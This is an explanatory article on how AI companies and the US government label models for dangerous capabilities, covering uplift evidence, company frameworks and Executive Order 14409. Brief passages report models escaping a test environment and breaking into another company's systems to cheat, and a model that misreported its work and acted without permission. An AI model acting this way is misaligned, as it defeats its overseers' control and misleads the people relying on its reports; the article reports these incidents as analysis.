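# Dangerous-capability designations for AI models and how they compare with later evidence

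## What a dangerous-capability label claims and how it can be wrong

A dangerous-capability designation, or label, is a formal or public statement that an AI model has, or may have, an ability that could help cause large-scale harm and is serious enough to call for special handling. The usual examples are developing software exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) and assisting with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. AI companies issue labels under their own safety policies, and governments issue them on national-security grounds. A label may lead to stronger safeguards, restricted access or a delayed release. Labels are now common on leading models. For example, OpenAI rates its flagship of November 2026 Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement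 Tier* (2026).

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it had never before applied to a model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as a way to make catastrophic misuse harder and to protect the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, from theft. The following month, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience began an eight-week trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). One group had the internet, and the other had the internet plus the leading language models, including Claude Opus 4. The models ran without safety classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Participants worked through laboratory tasks modeled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of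 the 77 people with language models finished the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

That result is weaker evidence against the label than it seems. Participants could choose among many models, so the trial did not isolate Claude Opus 4. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with language models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Anthropic had written that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the new protections, and it had never claimed that the model could turn a novice into a virologist.

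### Capability, safeguards, uplift and risk

A dangerous-capability label tends to conflate four things: what a model can do, what users can get from it with its safeguards in place, how much it adds to what people could already do, and how likely harm is.

A model's capability is what it can do without safeguards. Safeguards, such as refusals, classifiers and restricted access, limit how much of that capability reaches users. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the independent evaluator SecureBio received several versions of one OpenAI model that differed only in their safeguards. One test asks a model to get around the checks that DNA manufacturers run on their orders. The version without biological safeguards scored 69.8%, while the versions with the safeguards meant for the public refused every request. Both results are accurate, but a label based on the 69.8% describes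 a capability that an ordinary customer would not encounter. The gap between the two results lasts only as long as the safeguards do. SecureBio points out that a jailbreak, which gets a model to produce output its safeguards should block, could bypass the classifiers, and that developers may switch the classifiers off for trusted users. Users of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can remove the safeguards themselves.

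Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they already had. Those existing tools, whether the internet, older models or anything else, make up the baseline. In its simplest form:

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success at the baseline

In the laboratory trial, uplift was 5.2% minus 6.6%, or −1.4 percentage points. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are about equally compatible with a large drop in the success rate and with more than a doubling. Not all writers use "uplift" this way. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) defines capability uplift as AI performing complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise, without specifying a baseline.

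A model can give expert-level help and still add little to what public tools provide. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study run largely from Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts draft attack plans with and without a model. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. By one measure, expert-level instruction appeared across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains, but the study confirmed material uplift over public tools only in the radiological domain.

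Risk also depends on who is using the model and what other resources they have. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the point at which a given harm becomes feasible as a gate, and an actor's money, skill, materials and staff as a ladder for reaching it. AI adds rungs to the ladder. A model may explain uranium enrichment, but it doesn't supply centrifuges, so the same explanation does little for a lone amateur but might do a good deal for a state with a civilian nuclear industry. Risk also depends on how many people would attempt the harm and how well others can defend against it.

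Safety engineers have long distinguished ability from risk. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, take their definition of a risk threshold from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. By this definition, a risk threshold is the level of exposure to harm above which someone must act, and a democratic society sets it using numbers from technologists. The capability thresholds in AI companies' policies instead mark a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become due. Few of those policies connect capability thresholds to risk thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the policies of twelve companies, and every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" with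 no measurable condition. Readers therefore cannot infer a probability of harm from a label.

### Dangerous is not the same as misaligned

A dangerous-capability label is a claim about what a model can do. Misalignment is a separate matter, because a model is misaligned when it behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend. A model that helps a criminal write an exploit is dangerous even though it does what that user asked. A weak model might break its instructions while trying to help, which would make it misaligned but mostly harmless.

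Sometimes an incident involves both dangerous capability and misalignment. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that models undergoing an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to obtain information that helped them cheat on the test. The break-in required capability, and it was also a failure of alignment because nobody had asked the models to do it.

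Stelling and colleagues list three grounds on which developers usually argue that a model is safe: the model cannot do the harmful thing, outside controls would stop it, or it is unlikely to try. A dangerous-capability label removes only the first argument. The model may still be safe to release if its controls work, which requires separate testing.

### Precautionary and confirmed designations

A company or government makes a precautionary designation when it cannot rule a capability out, and a confirmed designation when the capability has been demonstrated. Under Anthropic's policy, the stronger protections apply if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections on Claude Opus 4 if further testing cleared the model. Two months later, OpenAI also made a precautionary designation.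 Its *ChatGPT agent System Card* treats the product as High in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Statements like these describe a company's evidence as much as they describe the model. They stay true even if the model later turns out to lack the capability, so they commit the company to less.

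OpenAI's designation of GPT-6 Astra moved from precautionary to confirmed. In early August 2026 the company said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had critical hacking abilities, and it slowed work on the model, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met it because, given the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By then, Astra had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system kernel and built working exploits in expert-led tests, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model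 OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

A later finding that a model falls short of the threshold therefore has different implications for precautionary and confirmed labels. A company that labels every model it cannot clear will, by design, label some models that fall short. If confirmed labels were wrong equally often, there would be a problem with the testing. Even a confirmed capability does not establish uplift or risk, since testers cannot learn from a working exploit in a laboratory how many attackers lacked one before.

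### Four ways a label can overstate a model

The examples in this table are invented.

| How the label overstates | Example | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The capability was absent | A company labels a model for writing exploits, but none of its exploits runs. | Tests by skilled outsiders, with safeguards off and ample time and tools |
| Weaker tools already supplied it | A label cites a model's advice on growing a bacterium, and a free model from two years earlier gives the same advice. | The same tasks run on older models, open-weight models and a search engine |
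| It appeared in tests but did not carry over to practice | A model outscores virologists on a written exam, yet novices who use it at the bench do no better than novices without it. | Controlled trials in which people carry out the real task |
| It was real but soon became ordinary | In March one model alone can find a certain kind of software flaw. By December five free ones can. | Dated records of when other models reached the same level |

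The absence of a capability is the hardest of these to establish. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester prompted it badly. A developer that suspects bad prompting will keep saying that it cannot rule the capability out.

How much a new model appears to add depends on which tools it is compared with. If evaluators compare each model only with the one before it, every increase can look small while the total grows large. Stelling and colleagues see a related hazard in companies measuring their risk against competitors' models, since standards could then slip across the industry. A fixed baseline, such as the internet without any language model, avoids this problem but overstates what the newest model adds for someone who already has an older one. A careful study would report comparisons with both the previous model and a fixed baseline.

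The gap between tests and practice is clearest in biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%, but the laboratory trial found no significant effect on finished work. Tacit knowledge, the feel for handling cells and liquids that text conveys badly, is probably only part of the explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice on choosing which DNA fragments to join, a step that needs no manual skill. Only 29 of the 77 people with language models used the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The other 48 might have failed at the bench anyway. Still, the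 result partly reflects abilities the models lacked, as well as any that failed to carry over to the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the trial is better evidence about the models of mid-2025 than about later ones.

A dangerous-capability label may have been right when it was issued even if other models soon gain the same capability. The main purpose of restricting a hacking model can be to give defenders a few extra months to repair software. The label becomes an overstatement only if people keep treating the model as exceptional after others have matched it.

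### False alarms, misses and quiet years

A false alarm is a label on a model that lacks the capability, and a miss occurs when a model has the capability but no label. A model that only repeats what older tools offered still has the capability, so labeling it is not a false alarm, even if the concern was exaggerated. A precautionary label is a false alarm if the capability proves absent, even though the company that issued it said nothing untrue.

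With tests of a given quality, a company that demands stronger proof before it labels a model will raise fewer false alarms but miss more models that have the capability. Misses are harder to count than false alarms because outsiders have a reason to check a label, but may not look closely at an unlabelled model until somebody misuses it.

A lack of disasters is very weak evidence that a warning about a rare harm was a false alarm, though people often treat it as proof. Suppose a warning, if correct, means that a model raises the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack from 0.1% to 1%. A year without an attack then has a 99% chance of happening if the warning is right and a 99.9% chance if it is wrong. Someone who initially gave the warning a 50% chance of being right should lower that to about 49.8% after one year without an attack, and to about 48% after ten. The absence of harm is stronger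 evidence when the predicted harm is common. If a correct warning implied a 90% chance of visible break-ins within the year, against 30% otherwise, a year without any should lower the same person's estimate from 50% to 12.5%.

Safeguards also make a lack of later harm harder to interpret, because developers often introduce them along with the label. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new classifiers, so a lack of attacks afterwards could mean that the model was never able to help with one, that the classifiers worked, or that nobody capable tried. This reasoning could excuse any warning, so checking a label requires evidence that doesn't depend on a catastrophe happening, such as tests with the safeguards off, trials against a stated baseline, and the same tasks run on weaker models.

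## How AI companies decide that a model has crossed a danger threshold

Most dangerous-capability labels come from the company that built the model, under a framework the company wrote for itself. The company needs no outside approval to issue a label under that framework or to decide against one. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers now build on them. Stelling and colleagues point out that California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, although what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

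Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follow roughly the same steps. The company first writes a threat model, which describes how an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. It then sets a capability threshold at the level of ability that would make the threat real. Testing the threat itself would be dangerous or illegal, so staff run proxy tests, such as exams and simulated attacks. Experts interpret the results, and executives decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. If they decide it has, the company applies safeguards.

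### What the thresholds require

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company tracks a capability only if the risk is "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". The tracked categories in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has two thresholds, a lower one called High and an upper one called Critical.

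OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the website AI Lab Watch, quotes this definition. "Counterfactual" assistance means uplift, which OpenAI measures against the tools available in 2021. The definition does not quantify "meaningful". Because the baseline predates modern chatbots, a new model can qualify as High even if it provides no more help than existing free models.

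The High threshold in cybersecurity covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this definition vague, and also too narrow because a model might make human hackers far more effective long before it automates their work. It also calls the Critical threshold extremely high. A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra met the threshold less than 18 months after OpenAI published this version of the framework.

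Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, in effect since July. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on December 2. It contains four thresholds:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** A model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
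- **New chemical and biological weapons.** A model can stand in for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team no longer needs to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists.
- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on AI systems that have enough access and autonomy to plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe.
- **Automated research and development.** AI can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of leading researchers.

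"Significantly" is not quantified either. The threshold for new weapons is somewhat more concrete, because footnotes suggest a team with millions of dollars, a pool of hundreds of specialists, and a weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The suggested baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Only the research threshold comes with a calculation. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a major reason. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81. Even this definition has been hard to apply. Anthropic revised it in April and again in July, when it clarified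 that the threshold would not be met if AI sped up research while other factors slowed it by the same amount.

Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity threshold, but the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. A company can therefore issue a prominent warning even when no threshold in its framework requires one.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches the first level for CBRN weapons when the help it gives people with low or moderate resources adds expected harm on a severe scale. The definition doesn't quantify the help or the harm. Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold below each critical level, so that a model gets a closer look before it reaches that level.

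### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra shows how a company tests for positive proof of a dangerous capability. The company first ran ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits, and Astra scored 100%. That score was hard to interpret because the model might have seen the answers in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protected area to run commands on the host computer, and it went from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system.

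Most assessments produce less direct evidence and depend more on judgment. Anthropic's first policy specified some tests in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a requirement to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold, reasoning that fixed tests could miss new risks or signal danger too early. The current policy gives little detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

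At Anthropic, internal specialists draft a risk report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who carries out the policy, then make the final decision. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides.

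Stelling and colleagues graded the policies of twelve companies and found that most left it unclear who had the final say. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% on that point and had the highest overall score, 34%, but it has since rewritten the policy that was graded.

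Companies respond differently when they decide that a model has crossed a threshold. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic keeps its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include classifiers, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security for the model's weights. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for a model labeled Critical, both during development and before release. For Astra, it isolated its testing environments more strictly and trained the model to resist misuse. OpenAI reported that, in a set of tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

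Anthropic's thresholds now guarantee less about its safeguards than they once did. Earlier versions of its policy committed the company to keeping its own models' risk acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development. GovAI thinks being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow.

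### Why a label can become the default

Proxy tests are usually better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one. A model that fails a basic virology exam probably can't guide a novice through making a virus, but one that passes may not be able to either. As models improve, they pass more of these tests, until the tests no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones, which researchers call saturation.

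Passing an exam for a dangerous capability becomes weaker evidence of that capability as more models without it pass. Suppose, for illustration, that a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has the capability, and that 95% of models with the capability would pass. When the exam is new, only 5% of models without the capability pass, so a pass raises the company's estimate from 20% to about 83%, and a failure lowers it to about 1%. Some years later, models have much more general knowledge, and 70% of those without the capability pass. A pass then raises the estimate only from 20% to about 25%.

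The company can then design a harder test, as OpenAI did for Astra, or apply the label without knowing whether the model has crossed the threshold. Harder tests need scarce experts and, in biology, may take months of laboratory work, while new models arrive every few weeks. If the policy requires a company to show that a model is safely below the threshold, the label applies by default when the company cannot show this.

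Weak testing can also make a capability seem absent. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic said that some of its evaluations had left out basic ways of getting better answers from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. The company thought this probably hadn't hidden much ability.

The same difficulty now affects assessments of capabilities other than weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage so that less would depend on those judgments.

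In December 2025, OpenAI went further and adopted the default before it had a model to label. Its models' score on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players break into systems to find hidden text, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. The company announced that it would plan "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels" in cybersecurity (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). The rise was evidence that the models had improved on an exercise with a known solution, but it did not show how well they would do against a defended company network.

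### The first precautionary labels

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model for which Anthropic activated ASL-3. The company reported that the model had more knowledge of CBRN weapons than earlier ones and that, unlike with every previous model, it could not rule out that the threshold had been crossed. In one of its trials, people who planned how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as people with only the internet. The trial measured the quality of their plans, which doesn't show that they could have produced a working weapon. Anthropic ruled out the need for the next level of protection, ASL-4, and on the same day it cleared the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 for release without ASL-3.

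In June 2025, OpenAI outlined stronger safeguards because its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). That July it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. This was the first product it treated as High. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence of how much the product could help a novice, so it based the label on a trend across models and on uncertainty about this one.

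OpenAI first applied its High label for cybersecurity in February 2026, to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had trained the model directly to find software vulnerabilities, so it almost certainly had some relevant skill. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could automate a cyberattack from start to finish, and again described the label as precautionary.

The companies did not claim in any of the three announcements that a model had demonstrated the ability to cause a catastrophe. But they chose labels that are easy to misread that way, since "High capability" sounds like a test result.

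### Designations up to December 2026

The table lists the main company designations since May 2025. "Rating only" means that OpenAI or press coverage reported the level without specifying whether the company had confirmed the capability.

| Model | Date | Domain and level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | CBRN weapons, ASL-3 | Precautionary |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Biology and chemistry, High | Precautionary |
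| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | CBRN weapons, alert threshold | Precautionary |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Cybersecurity, High | Precautionary |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Cybersecurity, no formal threshold | Confirmed, by Anthropic's account |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By August 2026 | Cybersecurity, High | Rating only |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 7, 2026 | Cybersecurity, Critical | Precautionary |
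| GPT-6 Astra | September 1, 2026 | Cybersecurity, Critical | Confirmed |
| Anthropic's expected future models | November 10, 2026 | Automated AI research | Forecast |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Cybersecurity, Critical; biology and chemistry, High; AI self-improvement, High | Rating only |

The two rows for GPT-6 Astra are dated 25 days apart. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities one day after reaching that conclusion, while testing was still under way. This gave other companies and governments early notice, but it also meant that the first public statement about Astra's level was based on a few days of results. In this case, the fuller assessment supported the warning.

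In a November filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met its research threshold. Unusually, it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its general pace of progress rather than on an existing model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, in which Anthropic judged that the model itself had not met the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects, so a forecast is enough to meet the threshold. People can't check this forecast by testing today's model and will only be able to judge it by how fast AI improves over the coming months.

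Some outside evidence suggests that the designation came late, if anything. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". It published the review five days before Anthropic's filing.

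### GPT-6.1 Astra and problems of behavior

In September 2026 OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behavior, not because the company had found a new dangerous capability. Pearl (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relaying a report by *The Wall Street Journal*, that the model behaved worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

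Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and stopping it from giving up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was reportedly less prone to giving up than earlier models, and that improvement may also have led it to overstep. Pearl concluded that OpenAI had a faulty product and deserved credit for not releasing it.

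OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical label because it judged the safeguards sufficient, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's conduct. Readers therefore can't tell from a capability label whether a company will release a model, or conclude from a canceled release that the model was unusually capable. News coverage can easily confuse capability labels with release decisions, especially when both models have nearly the same name. OpenAI had already written in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the current Preparedness Framework, with stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training.

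### Costly caution or marketing

People who trust company warnings argue that a company seeking only attention would not slow its own products. OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 gives this argument some support. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored. It also warned customers that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to hacking.

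The designation caused only some of this burden. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra was not involved, and OpenAI would have had reason to tighten its security even without the designation. The measures that clearly followed the August 7 warning were narrower. OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, and extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. These measures were still a real burden, though the figures come from OpenAI itself.

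Anthropic makes a similar case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that he announced on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. If the pause lasts, it will be stronger evidence of that willingness than any statement of principle, because competitors can win customers in the meantime.

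One interpretation of these designations is that they are marketing, since a warning about a model's power also advertises that power. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity this way when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, calls it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and in the next sentence announces that it is the first to reach Critical. OpenAI had confirmed the label two days earlier. Buyers who want a strong programming model could easily take the designation as a recommendation.

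A reputation for caution also has commercial value. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which good safety practices attract talented staff and push competitors to copy them. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes respond in a similar way. These benefits are also a reason a company might want to be seen issuing warnings.

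The timing of Anthropic's research designation fits either reading. The designation appeared in a prospectus, which a company uses to sell shares, and a company may look like a good investment if its AI speeds up its own research. But securities law makes companies liable for misleading investors, which discourages them from exaggerating progress or hiding risks.

Evidence from inside the companies makes it hard to treat the warnings as purely marketing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates. It reports that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and that some feared executives would put profits first. People who criticize their own executives are unlikely to be repeating a sales message, but they could still be mistaken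 about the models. Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't judge how much each of them knew.

METR's review is more useful here because it is an outside check on a company's decision, although it relied on private data from Anthropic. METR found that a model might have crossed one threshold before Anthropic acknowledged it. If Anthropic had exaggerated for publicity, the review should have found thresholds declared too early. However, this is only one case, it concerns research automation rather than weapons or hacking, and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the published review.

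A company may sincerely fear what its model can do and also be pleased that the warning makes headlines. Its motives affect how much to trust claims it hasn't supported with evidence, but they matter less once outsiders can test the model. OpenAI, for example, had commercial reasons to call Astra powerful, but Astra did break out of a hardened browser.

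## How governments designate models on national-security grounds

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a US government label, "covered frontier model", for AI models with advanced hacking ability. An intelligence agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. Governments also apply national-security labels to AI companies and products for reasons largely unrelated to the models' capabilities, such as distrust of the supplier or its home country.

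### Executive Order 14409

The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities", set the threshold at which a model counts as covered, and design a voluntary framework for working with developers. The group included the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects military networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

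The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer may never see the assessment of its own model.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. That early release is limited, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony because he didn't want to endanger the US lead over China, according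 to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

The order also bars reading section 3 as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Trump probably had little choice. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that he could not lawfully have created such a system unless an existing statute allowed it or Congress passed a new one.

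A designation can widen access to a model as well as delay it. Another part of the order directs CISA to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The government wants defenders to have the strongest hacking models before attackers do. Anthropic gave the same reason for sharing Claude Mythos Preview with selected organizations.

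The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order never defines a covered frontier model. The order also gives no standard of proof, so it is unclear from the order whether the NSA must confirm a capability before designating a model or may designate one as a precaution, as the companies do. Because the designation covers only hacking, it would exclude a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at writing exploits.

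### The framework finished in August

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework. It did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day, officials met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to the arrangement.

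Most of what the public knows comes from people familiar with that meeting, whose accounts appear in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). A covered model is reportedly closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents a national-security risk, though one source said officials hadn't clearly defined the last two conditions. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Officials from several agencies then review it in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company's own employees may face limits on using it during the review.

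Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that the White House told major developers in August that the testing program would not include them. Two models with identical hacking scores could therefore be treated differently because only one can be downloaded. The exclusion also covers the Chinese models that most worry US officials, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Including those models would be hard, since the program is voluntary and Chinese companies have little reason to give the NSA early access. But if the framework excludes open-weight models, it will miss some dangerous ones however good its tests are.

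The government has not named the trusted partners either. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) wrote that roughly 100 organizations had early access and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covered.

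No model was publicly known to have been designated a covered frontier model by early December 2026. GPT-6 Astra is an obvious candidate, given its Critical rating, but the public doesn't know whether the NSA has designated it. The NSA does seem to be reviewing models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on December 6 that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people know, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The article did not name them.

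Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from two events in June that the framework is less voluntary than the order suggests. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said it was doing so at the government's request. The Center, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that companies now know what may happen if they refuse. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also calls the arrangement "de facto" licensing. OpenAI may have agreed for its own reasons, but the export controls gave any company in its position a strong reason to cooperate.

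### Secret tests and secret results

The administration has good reasons to classify at least some of the process. A useful hacking test may contain unpatched software flaws or methods the NSA uses against foreign networks. If developers knew the exact tests, they could train a model to pass them or to score just under the threshold, and the results would reveal little about its ability. The NSA also has expertise that civilian agencies lack. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack leading models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis.

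Some outside experts want more classified work of this kind. In *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*, Bailey (2026) argues that Mythos caught officials off guard because they had no reliable way to learn what companies found in their own tests. Companies may tell the government more when they know the information will stay secret.

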